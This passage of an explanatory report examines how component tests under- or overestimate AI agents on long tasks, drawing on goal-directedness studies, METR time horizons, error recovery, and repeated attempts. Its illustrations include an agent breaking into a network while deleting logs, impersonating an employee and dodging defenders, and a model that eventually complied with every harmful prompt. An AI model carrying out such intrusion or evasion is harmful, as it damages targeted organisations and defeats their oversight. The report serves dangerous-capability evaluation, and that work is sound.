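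A third 1989 study, by Daniel Gopher, Maya Weil and David Siegel, also kept the whole game intact and changed the priority of its subtasks, an early form of the variable-priority training that did so well in the pooled experiments. *The Relationship between Intelligence and Training Gains Is Moderated by Training Strategy* describes a later team's sessions, in which players tried to improve one sub-score at a time during practice. Before and after practice, they played three games for the highest total. Hart and Battiste, in a paper on training helicopter pilots with the game, wrote that Gopher's method was among the more successful in the project. The Israeli Air Force's flight school later developed and evaluated a trainer based on Space Fortress, hoping to teach pilots to manage their attention under a heavy workload.

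The success of part practice is consistent with the idea that time-sharing needs practice of its own. Fabiani's subtask group spent only part of its time on subtasks, so its members could learn to combine them in the remaining time. The researchers had also chosen the subtasks to teach the elements of what they took to be the best strategy, whereas people practising alone had to find their own. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of practising parts with the effect of good guidance, and part practice without that guidance might have helped less.

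Later results are also mixed. *The Jig-saw of Part-task Training in Dynamic Task Environments* reports an experiment in which 78 young adults learned the video game Tetris, either as a whole or with separate practice on one important element. The results suggested that whole-task training may work best for tasks with highly interdependent parts. *Identifying training modalities to improve multitasking in older adults* found, like several earlier studies, that shifting priorities improved coordination more than fixed priorities did. Two other studies had found no difference, possibly because they used simple tasks at fixed intervals, which leave people little freedom in how to coordinate them.

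### When the environment waits

A typical AI agent never has to respond to a circle and a tone at the same moment, because its scaffold runs one command at a time and adds the result to the text that the model reads before writing the next command. A file does not change while the model is writing a command, unless another program or person changes it. The text the model reads can also include the rules for every part of the task, so the agent does not have to recall one set of rules after using another, as an unpractised person does.

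A human intruder hiding their traces on a network might, under pressure, have to watch for signs of detection while typing the next command. An agent can issue the command, read the server's log, decide what to delete and then carry on. These activities compete for a person's attention, but the agent can do them in sequence, so the human evidence on concurrent parts gives no reason to expect the agent to perform worse when it combines them.

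The two goals can still conflict. Suppose the quickest way to pass the break-in exercise is to try thousands of passwords, which would set off an alarm on a monitored network. An agent could pass that exercise and a separate log-deletion exercise, yet have no way of breaking in undetected. Unlimited attention would not help, because the same action has to meet both requirements. Evaluators still need to test such requirements together, even when the agent has no time limit.

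Agents could again have the trouble humans have with doing several things at once when events continue while they work. A defender might notice the intrusion and start closing accounts while the agent is still working out its next step. An agent impersonating an employee on a phone call has to keep talking while it looks up the answer to a security question, because a long silence may give it away. A login code may expire before the agent has found where to enter it. In each case, the agent could pass untimed exercises in every skill involved and still fail the whole task, so those exercises would overestimate what it can do.

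How much an agent loses in such cases depends on what it can hand over to ordinary software. A model that took several seconds to write each command would fail at Space Fortress, because its ship would drift out of bounds before the first shot. The same model might write a short program that steers the ship and times the missiles to the millisecond. Writing such a program is harder when the task is a conversation or a contest with a skilled defender, because the program would have to make the judgements that the model makes slowly.

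### Fewer measurements inside a larger task

Agents can also do worse on a whole task when they only have to do one thing at a time. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on measuring and stacking simulated blocks through typed commands. The environment responded to each command and then waited for the next.

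Each block was between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, the standard deviation is 0.8 cm for a single reading and 0.4 cm for the average of four. A model that measures repeatedly can identify the tallest blocks much more reliably than one that measures once.

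The researchers set four whole tasks and tested the abilities that each required separately.

| Whole task | What the model had to do | Component tests |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive Effort | Given the heights, name the split of all the blocks into two towers that makes the lower one as tall as possible | Listing, evaluating and choosing arrangements |
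| Plan and Execute | Find such a split and build it, despite random changes to its actions and irrelevant text | The three tests for Cognitive Effort, plus building a specified arrangement |
| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights | All five |

Everitt and colleagues used the component results to predict how well each model would do if it used its abilities fully. For the first task, they recorded the errors in the model's height estimates when estimating was the entire task. They then took the blocks from a real run, added a randomly drawn error from that record to each true height, and picked the two blocks with the greatest resulting heights. The combined true height of those two blocks was the result of one simulation. They averaged 10,000 such results to get the expected score if the model measured as carefully in the whole task as in the component test.

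They defined goal-directedness, *GD*, as the share of the possible improvement over random behaviour that the model achieved:

*GD* = (*A* − *B*) / (*F* − *B*)

Here *A* is the model's average score on the whole task, *B* is the average score from random choices, and *F* is the simulation's estimate of the best average score an agent with the same measured abilities could get. For example, if towers average 15 cm with random choices and 17 cm with the model's choices, and would average 18 cm if the model fully used its abilities, then *GD* is 2/3. A value of 1 means the model fully uses its measured abilities, and a value above 1 means the component tests underestimated them.

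The advantage of this measure is that a model with weak perception can still score 1 if it does as well as its perception allows. The formula measures the shortfall from the component scores, whatever the cause, although the measure's name suggests motivation.

The researchers ran each model 30 times on every task and component test with three, four and five blocks. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on some tasks, especially those that required measuring. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several readings of each, and then built poor towers without taking any more.

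Some abilities carried over to the larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close to full goal-directedness on every task, and on the two that involved measuring, their shortfall was small enough that it could have been due to chance. In Plan and Execute, both models built towers as well as they had in the separate building test. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building on its own, but did no better than the other models on the full task. Several models also showed full goal-directedness on Cognitive Effort. Everitt and colleagues wonder whether performance on a step drops less when the step comes last, as building does, but they did not test this by changing the order.

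The loss may have arisen in training. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to give short outputs and finish quickly, which conflicts with measuring a toy block ten times. The component test may also have made the model more careful than it would otherwise be, because being asked only for a block's height makes it clear that accuracy matters. In the whole task, the model has to work that out for itself.

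Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance on Information Gathering, and telling it that its answer didn't matter lowered it. Even with the encouragement, the model scored far below what its component results predicted.

The researchers queried the eight models in March and April 2025, and all of them now belong to earlier generations. The researchers also tried reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, but excluded them because these models often made up the environment's replies. None of the models had a scaffold with aids such as planning tools. The results show that such a loss can occur, but its size in current agents needs a new measurement.

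### Longer contexts

The length of the task could be a simpler explanation for the missing measurements. Everything an agent reads and writes during an attempt builds up in its context, the text available to the model when it writes the next step. Models may use that text less reliably as it grows, and Everitt and colleagues cite four papers from 2024 on the problem. A component test starts with an almost empty context, so it could miss the effect.

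To check this, the researchers gave the three Gemini models the component tasks one after another without clearing the context. A model first estimated the height of block *a*, then of block *b*, and so on, and only then received the instruction to build. By that point its context was at least as long as in the whole task, and similar in form.

Performance with long contexts was generally better than on the whole task, and often about as good as in the isolated tests, so context length alone could not explain most of the loss. The main exception was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which got worse with long contexts in the Combined task with four or more blocks and in Information Gathering with three, though the Information Gathering results had a lot of random variation. The researchers did not run this check on the OpenAI and Anthropic models, so context length could still account for some of GPT-4o's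 trouble with building.

The check also covers only short tasks. Everitt and colleagues generally discarded runs that had not finished after about 100 steps, and one of their published runs took 12. An agent attempting AISI's simulated network attack, a 20-hour job for a person, has far more text to keep track of. A model that can keep track of a block-stacking run might still overlook a password it read hours earlier.

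When the context fills up, some scaffolds replace the earlier turns with a summary, and the agent then depends on what the summary includes. Suppose the summary includes a working password for a file server but omits that two failed logins have brought another account close to being locked. The agent may try that account again and lock it. A short component test never triggers a summary, so it cannot reveal this failure. Summaries can also help by removing clutter and some of the agent's earlier errors, so evaluators have to measure whether they help or hurt for each model and scaffold. An evaluator could give the agent the same exercise with a fresh context, with the full record of a long run, and with a summary of that record, and compare the pass rates.

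### Where the human results mislead

When parts of a task must be done at the same time, human results lead evaluators to underestimate agents whose environment doesn't change while they decide what to do. For example, an evaluator might expect an agent to struggle with a break-in because it also has to hide its traces. That would underestimate the agent, unless the two goals conflicted or a defender was responding in real time.

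When a task consists of steps done in order, the human results are too optimistic and might lead an evaluator to trust component scores too much. People lost nothing by practicing such steps separately, but most of the models in Everitt's experiment did worse at measuring blocks and then stacking them than their separate scores predicted. An evaluator shouldn't treat this shortfall as a lasting limit, though. Taking the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time recovered much of the lost performance, and anyone who wanted the agent to succeed could do the same.

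## How errors build up over a long task

The earlier estimate of 35% success on ten steps at 90% each assumed that an agent is as reliable on the tenth step as on the first. It might get worse as it goes, because its mistakes pile up in its context or leave the computer in a bad state. It might also get better, if the difficult part is understanding the problem and the rest is routine. Statisticians call the chance of failing at the next moment, given no failure so far, the hazard rate. Component tests that always start fresh will overestimate the agent's reliability on the whole task if the hazard rate rises during the task, and underestimate it if the rate falls.

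### How METR measures time horizons

Most of the evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced its method. METR assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a person a few seconds, and the longest take about 30 hours. METR's staff timed themselves on the shortest tasks. For most of the others, METR used the times of outside professionals with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded.

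The researchers then ran each agent about eight times on every task and fitted a logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a human, and *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the agent's chance of success on the curve is 50%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

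The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR updates as it tests new models, reports that when agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people do. METR also warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Someone asking whether an agent could complete a project of several weeks therefore has to extrapolate, and the answer depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

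### The same risk in every minute

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple shape, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human time. Suppose a task consists of *n* steps that would each take a person *m* minutes. The agent has to complete them all, and has the same independent chance *p* of completing each one. Its chance of completing the task is then *p*^*n*. A person would need *t* = *nm* minutes for the whole task, so the chance is also *p*^(*t*/*m*). If *h* is the length at which this chance equals one half, the formula becomes:

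chance of success = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

If each step takes one minute and the agent has a 99% chance of getting it right, it has a 50% chance of completing a 69-minute task and a 25% chance of completing a 138-minute one. Doubling the task's length squares the chance of completing it. In Ord's example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

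Under the formula, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that would be 19 minutes. METR estimated 15, and Ord considered the difference within the margin of error. He found that his curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic curve, with one fewer parameter.

This model would make an evaluator's job much easier. An agent that passes half-hour exercises 90% of the time would complete a four-hour project 43% of the time, however the evaluator divided the project. The derivation assumes that one failed step ruins the whole task, so Ord took the model's good fit as indirect evidence that agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

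Human success rates on METR's tasks fell more slowly than a constant hazard would predict. People succeeded about 50% of the time at 1.5 hours, which implies 6% at 12 hours if the hazard is constant, but their actual success rate at 12 hours was above 20%.

### A curve that flattens

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis that lets the hazard change with time. Written with the 50% horizon, it is:

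chance of success = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*)

When *k* is 1, this is Ord's original formula. The hazard falls as tasks get longer if *k* is below 1 and rises if *k* is above 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton estimated *k* at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models.

Ord explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) that the reanalysis changed his mind because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He puts the typical value of *k* for agents at about 0.6, and it hardly changed over the years even as the models' horizons grew enormously.

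The formula gives these chances of success for an agent or person whose 50% horizon is *h*:

| Length of task | *k* = 1 (constant hazard) | *k* = 0.6 (agents, according to Ord) | *k* = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of *h* | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| *h* | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice *h* | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Four times *h* | 6% | 20% | 31% |

On tasks four times as long as the horizon, the constant-hazard model would underestimate a typical agent's chance of success by a factor of three. On short tasks, it would overestimate that chance. The correction is small for some AI models. At a *k* of 0.9, the top of Hamilton's range, the chance of success at four times the horizon is 9%, compared with 6% under constant hazard.

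Multiplying component scores is more misleading when the curve is flatter. An agent with a one-hour horizon and a *k* of 0.6 passes 84% of six-minute tasks. A four-hour project contains forty six-minute stretches, so multiplying gives a success rate of 0.84 to the fortieth power, or about 0.1%. The success rate on the curve is 20%. The multiplied estimate would be too low by a factor of about 200, which makes a dangerous agent look safe.

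However, neither end of the curve is well established. Ord notes that METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, and that the Weibull gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. He leans towards the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he regards any estimate of 99% reliability as deeply uncertain. He was puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon. A model with a lower, more human *k* should show this pattern, yet its estimated *k* was close to that of other agents. Ord suspects noise, since there is little data on any single model.

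### Why the curve doesn't describe a single run

METR's curves compare short tasks with different, longer tasks. They don't follow an agent through one task, so a *k* of 0.6 doesn't show that an agent becomes more reliable as it works. A mixture of easier and harder tasks can produce the same curve even if the hazard stays constant throughout each run.

Suppose an agent's half-life is four hours on easy tasks and 15 minutes on hard ones, and half the tasks of every length are easy. Its average success rate is then 50% on 45-minute tasks. On three-hour tasks, it completes 59% of the easy ones and almost none of the hard ones, so the average is 30%. A constant hazard across all tasks would have given 6%. The average is higher because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy ones, not because the agent has become more reliable.

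Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and METR's data fit it. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked at all the sets of repeated runs by one model on one task. In 83% of the sets, every run had the same result. About 60% would have if the runs were independent and their chance of success depended only on task length.

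Zhao proved that no Weibull or logistic curve, however precisely measured, can rule out a hazard that rises within each task, but repeated runs can help. With a constant hazard, four runs of a 15-minute task carry as much total risk as one run of an hour-long task of the same difficulty per minute. The length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding four times out of four should then be a quarter of its ordinary horizon. If the hazard fell during each run with a *k* of 0.6, that length should be about a tenth of the horizon. Merlet Echavarría (2026), whose estimate Zhao cites, found that it was shorter than the horizon by a factor of only 2.33 on average across models. In Zhao's framework, that corresponds to a *k* of about 1.6, which means the hazard rises as the agent works.

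Zhao's own analysis points the same way for five leading models in METR's first data release. In the second release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The method also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that goes on for another hour. METR's data can't confirm this because no task appears at two lengths. The same pattern could also appear if human time is only a loose guide to difficulty. So these results give no good evidence that agents become more reliable during a run, and some weak evidence that they become less reliable.

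The time a task takes humans seems to be an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI models. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for the models, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. An evaluator who saw an agent do as well on half-hour tasks as on three-minute ones might expect it to do equally well on five-hour tasks, and would probably overestimate it.

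The human figure of 0.37 is no more reliable. The contractors and staff whom METR timed probably differed in skill, and mixing strong and weak performers flattens a curve just as mixing tasks does. Kwa and colleagues also measured task lengths only from successful attempts, 286 out of roughly 460 for their main set of longer tasks, so someone who gave up after six hours added nothing to a task's recorded length. For 21 tasks, they had to rely on estimates. People's success falls more slowly than agents' as METR's tasks get longer, but nobody has shown that this is because people recover better from mistakes.

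### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A better way to find out what happens during a run is to add more steps of the same kind. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that matched common five-letter words with integers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge.

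All but the smallest models in the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, was less than 50% likely to get through 15 turns without a mistake. A model with 99% accuracy on every turn would have an 86% chance. Testing the component skills separately would not have revealed the problem, because the models stayed nearly perfect over many turns when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of them. The errors came from keeping track of the total while doing both.

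Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so an early error did not make every later turn count as wrong. To find the cause of the decline, they replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had chosen. With a fully correct history, the smaller models were still less accurate on turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that long contexts reduce accuracy somewhat. The more wrong answers the researchers put into the history, the further accuracy fell.

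Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They argue that language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and that the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake. Larger models showed the same effect. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of parameters, were almost perfect on turn 100 when their history was correct, but less accurate when it contained errors.

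Reasoning models did much better. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. This may be because their training rewards correct results rather than likely text, or because the software removes their earlier reasoning from the context, so they approach each turn afresh. Deleting old turns also helped the non-reasoning models, but this works only when the next step needs nothing from the deleted turns. Asking models to check their earlier answers gave mixed results, partly because the checking used up context and introduced new errors.

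The researchers also tested how many steps a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 432, while large models that answered without reasoning could not get past six. If its error rate was constant, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 10,000 steps. Reliability that high is hard to measure with component tests. A model that is right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of a perfect score on 100 separate trials, and one that is right 99.9% of the time has a 90% chance. If both score 100 out of 100, an evaluator can't tell them apart, though the first has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row and the second 693.

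Adding up numbers is very different from breaking into a network, and all these models are now old. Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern in published records of failed agents on three more realistic tests. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, which sets research questions, 33% on the simulated shopping site WebShop and 48% on the household simulation ALFWorld. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective. A reasoning model's earlier actions may also cause problems even if its earlier answers don't affect it. If it has overwritten a configuration file, for example, the file stays wrong however carefully the model reasons about the next step.

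### Noticing and repairing mistakes

Agents have become better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues classified failed runs by two OpenAI models. An early GPT-4 agent kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its 31 failed runs, while the later reasoning model o1 did so in 2 of 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up or submitting an answer too early, though the tasks it failed were also harder.

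Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, directly measured how often agents recover from errors. Two language models marked errors in 1,259 records of agents working on websites and desktop applications, and three researchers checked every mark. In one record, an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed on the next step and returned to the airline's site three steps later. The agents repaired 725 of the 1,403 errors, often within a few steps. They repaired 55% of errors on the desktop tests and 33% on the web tests, but the two groups of tests used different models and scaffolds, so the difference is weak evidence about which kind of task makes errors easier to repair.

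Repairing about half of its mistakes greatly improves an agent's chance of completing a long task. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 10% of steps, and any mistake it doesn't repair ends the attempt. If it repairs 55% of its mistakes, only 4.5% of steps end the attempt, and its chance of completing ten steps rises from 35% to 63%. Whether an evaluator should adjust component test scores for repairs depends on how the tests are run. If the tests let the agent check and redo its work, the scores already include most of the repairs. Tests that end at the first answer underestimate the agent, because they count as failures some mistakes that it would have discovered at the next step of the real task.

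An agent that always fixes 55% of its mistakes has a lower hazard throughout a task, which makes its horizon about 2.2 times as long but leaves *k* unchanged. The hazard would fall during the task only if the agent made fewer mistakes or repaired a larger share of them as it went along.

Smaller models recover from errors much less often. *ReflectPO* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on two sets of conversations that required it to use software tools. Qwen3-8B made errors in 79% of runs on one set and 96% on the other. As judged by another model, it later recovered from about 19% of its faulty steps and corrected every error in only 14% of the runs that contained one.

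Recovery also depends on whether the task reveals the mistake. An agent that enters a wrong password gets an error message, but one that is wrong about which server holds the valuable files may not find out until much later, if at all. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, cites research showing that models do not reliably improve their reasoning when they have only their own judgement to go by, and sometimes make it worse. One comparison in the survey found that GPT-3.5, which answered 66% of questions correctly, fixed 27% of its errors, while a model that answered 94% correctly fixed only 17%. The stronger model's remaining errors may have been harder to fix. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and Kwa and colleagues saw agents struggle more where feedback was unclear. Success rates on such tasks could therefore overestimate how well agents would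 do on projects where mistakes stay hidden.

An agent cannot undo some mistakes from inside the run. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how an early error can spread through both the agent's context and its environment. The paper's software saves the two together at regular points, so that the agent can return to an earlier state while keeping what it learned from the failed attempt. This raised success rates across several models and scaffolds, but it works only where the operator controls the environment. An intruder, for example, can restore their own computer to an earlier state, but cannot restore a target company's network or undo an alarm its security team has already seen.

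Component tests that start from a clean machine miss this kind of damage. One remedy is to borrow Sinha's method and plant a realistic mistake in the work the agent inherits, such as a mislabelled server or a password copied with one character missing. Comparing pass rates from clean and faulty starting points would show how much an earlier error lowers the pass rate and how often the agent finds it.

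## Repeated attempts

An agent that can't repair a mistake may still be able to start again. Its operator can restore the computer to an earlier state and rerun the task, or run many copies of the agent at once, and only one attempt has to succeed. A test that allows a single attempt therefore tends to underestimate what the agent can do for an operator who is willing to run it repeatedly. How much it underestimates depends on whether later attempts fail for the same reasons as the first, and on whether anyone can tell when an attempt has worked.

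### The arithmetic of another attempt

Evaluators describe the benefit of repetition with pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. Suppose every attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding and the attempts don't affect one another. One attempt fails with chance 1 − *p*, so all *k* fail with chance (1 − *p*)^*k*. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds:

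pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If an agent has a 5% chance of success on each attempt, ten attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one success, and a hundred attempts have a 99.4% chance. An evaluator who stops after ten attempts will see only failures about 60% of the time, and may conclude that the agent can't do the task.

Evaluators rarely know *p*, and putting the observed success rate into the formula gives an estimate that is too low on average. Many instead use a method that Mark Chen and colleagues published in 2021. They run the agent *n* times, with *n* at least as large as *k*, and calculate the share of all possible sets of *k* runs that contain at least one success. For example, Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten runs. There are 252 ways to pick five of the ten runs, and 21 of them contain no success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92%.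 But ten runs are very little data. If the true success rate is anywhere from 7% to 65%, pass@5 is anywhere from 30% to over 99%.

In the earlier example, an agent with a 90% chance of completing each of ten steps finished the whole task in 35% of runs. If the agent retries each failed step once, and the second try is independent of the first, both tries fail only 1% of the time. The chance of completing all ten steps is then 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90%. Repeating the whole task works almost as well. The chance that five independent runs all fail is 0.65 to the fifth power, or about 12%, so at least one succeeds about 88% of the time.

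Retrying single steps takes between 10 and 11 step attempts on average, while repeating whole runs takes about 25, even if the operator stops at the first success. But the agent has to notice each failed step when it happens, whereas an operator who repeats whole runs only has to check the final result. If the agent notices just half of its failed steps, and each one it misses ruins the task, one retry per step raises its chance of completing the task from 35% to 57%.

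### Failures with a shared cause

The 90% figure also assumes that a second try is as likely to succeed as the first. A second try may well work if the first failed through bad luck, but it probably won't if the first failed because the agent misunderstood the server's software.

Engineers who estimate the chance of human error in nuclear power stations have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Their field, human reliability analysis, still relies on a 1983 handbook by Swain and Guttmann, which gives rules for how much one error raises the chance of the next. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) sets out these rules. Under "high dependence", an action that would independently fail with chance *N* fails with chance (1 + *N*)/2 after an earlier failure, halfway between *N* and certainty.

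The table applies the handbook's five levels to an agent that retries each failed step once, with an *N* of 0.1.

| Dependence on the first failure | Chance that the retry fails | Value when *N* = 0.1 | Chance of completing all ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.10 | 90% |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 | 0.145 | 86% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 | 0.23 | 79% |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 | 0.55 | 57% |
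| Complete | 1 | 1 | 35% |

Further retries might add very little. Suppose the high-dependence rule holds because half of the agent's failures have a lasting cause, such as a misreading that it never corrects. Even unlimited retries would then raise the success rate to only 95% on each step and 60% on the whole task.

The table shows how sensitive the result is to dependence, but not which row applies. Swain and Guttmann wrote their rules for people carrying out one action after another, not for agents repeating the same step. Yang and Park point out that the handbook's values had no documented basis, and that Swain and Guttmann recommended revising them once there was data. Yang and Park's estimates come from student operators starting up a simulated reactor. The estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from 20% to 100%, on a scale where high dependence is 50%, and each relied on only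 one or two students who had failed at both actions. An evaluator can measure an agent's dependence directly by letting it retry after failures and counting how often it fails again.

An operator might try to avoid shared causes by using different models. Software engineers once hoped for the same benefit from N-version programming, in which several people each write a program to the same specification and the system accepts the output that most of the programs produce. The method should be very reliable if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption with students at two American universities. Working separately, the students wrote 27 programs that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program first had to pass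 200 test cases.

The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and every other program was right more than 99% of the time. Yet on some inputs, eight programs failed together. Even if every program had failed on 1% of inputs, more often than any of them did, the chance of eight failing together at least once in a million tests would have been roughly 1 in 5,000 if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. They had suspected that people make the same mistakes on the hard parts of a problem, and when they asked the programmers which parts were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

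Supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that small changes in how the programmers worked would not have prevented many of the shared failures. The method remained expensive because each extra version cost about as much as the first. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made extra versions so cheap that people are experimenting with the idea again.

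Language models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice among three wrong answers would give 33%. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. In both datasets, models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This suggests that an operator who picks the best few models gets less variety than expected from using different companies. However, the comparison covers only questions that both models missed, so it doesn't show how often one model succeeds where another fails.

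In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave ten recent models one attempt at each of 157 planning tasks, mostly household chores, navigation and science experiments in simulated settings. OpenAI's Astra solved 126. Google's Gemini 4 Argon solved 11 that Astra did not, and the remaining eight models added only five more, so at least one model solved 142 of the tasks.

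Astra and Gemini together left 20 tasks unsolved, and all ten models together left 15, eight of which required the agent to sit down on something. If the models had failed independently, their individual success rates imply that the pair would have left about nine tasks unsolved and the ten probably none. Even the gains from adding models may exaggerate the value of variety, because each model had only one attempt and Astra might have solved some of the same tasks on a second.

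A failure that every model shares can also come from errors in the test. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models missed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same answer, and six of the seven had a wrong answer key or more than one correct option. When every agent fails a component test, an evaluator should therefore check the test before concluding that agents can't do the step.

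### Why average scores improve slowly

Putting an average success rate into the pass@*k* formula overestimates an agent whenever the tests differ in difficulty, much as it does when attempts depend on each other. Suppose an agent passes 25% of its runs on a set of component tests. If it has a 25% chance on every test, it will solve 94% of them with ten attempts at each. But if it has a 50% chance on half of the tests and no chance on the others, it will solve just under 50%.

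Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used this effect to explain a puzzle. On any single task, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks exponentially, because each new attempt multiplies it by 1 − *p*. Yet earlier studies had found that the average over many tasks improves far more slowly, along a power law:

−log(average pass@*k*) ≈ *ak*^(−*b*)

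Here *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the model and the tasks. When most tasks have been solved, the left-hand side is close to the share that remain unsolved. If *b* is 1, doubling the number of attempts halves that share.

Early attempts solve the easy tasks, so the remaining tasks are increasingly hard. Suppose *p*, the chance that one attempt solves a given task, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks. The share of tasks still unsolved after *k* attempts is then the average of (1 − *p*)^*k*, which is 1/(*k* + 1). Nine attempts leave 10% unsolved, and 99 attempts leave 1%. If every task had a *p* of 50%, nine attempts would leave only 0.2%.

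Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed the exponential pattern on individual tasks, with data from small models on 128 mathematics problems and from larger ones on 159 prompts for harmful content. They also proved that the average follows a power law only if enough tasks have success rates close to zero, and that the number of such tasks determines *b*. One small model, Llama 3 8B, was an exception that fits this explanation. It complied with every harmful prompt within the permitted number of attempts. With no prompts left that almost always failed, its average success rate rose faster than a power law.

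If an agent has some chance of completing a task and its attempts are independent, its chance of failing every time falls exponentially with the number of attempts. This holds even when its average success across many tests rises slowly, so the average can mislead someone assessing one dangerous project into thinking that further attempts are hardly worth making. The average is also little evidence of whether that project is one of the tasks on which the agent rarely succeeds. To find out, an evaluator has to repeat the project, or the steps it depends on, many times.

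### AISI's experiments with larger budgets

An agent can make its repeated attempts inside one long run, or an operator can start several fresh runs. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared the two at AISI. Their main experiment used three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), released between May 2025 and March 2026. The models worked on five sets of tasks:

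- TerminalBench, in which an agent does technical jobs from a command line
- SWE-Bench Pro, which sets problems in real software projects
- FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems
- Humanity's Last Exam, which asks expert questions from many subjects
- HealthBench, which grades answers to medical conversations

The researchers added AISI's earlier results for ten models on 71 capture-the-flag challenges and for five models on "The Last Ones". The study covered twelve models and seven benchmarks in total.

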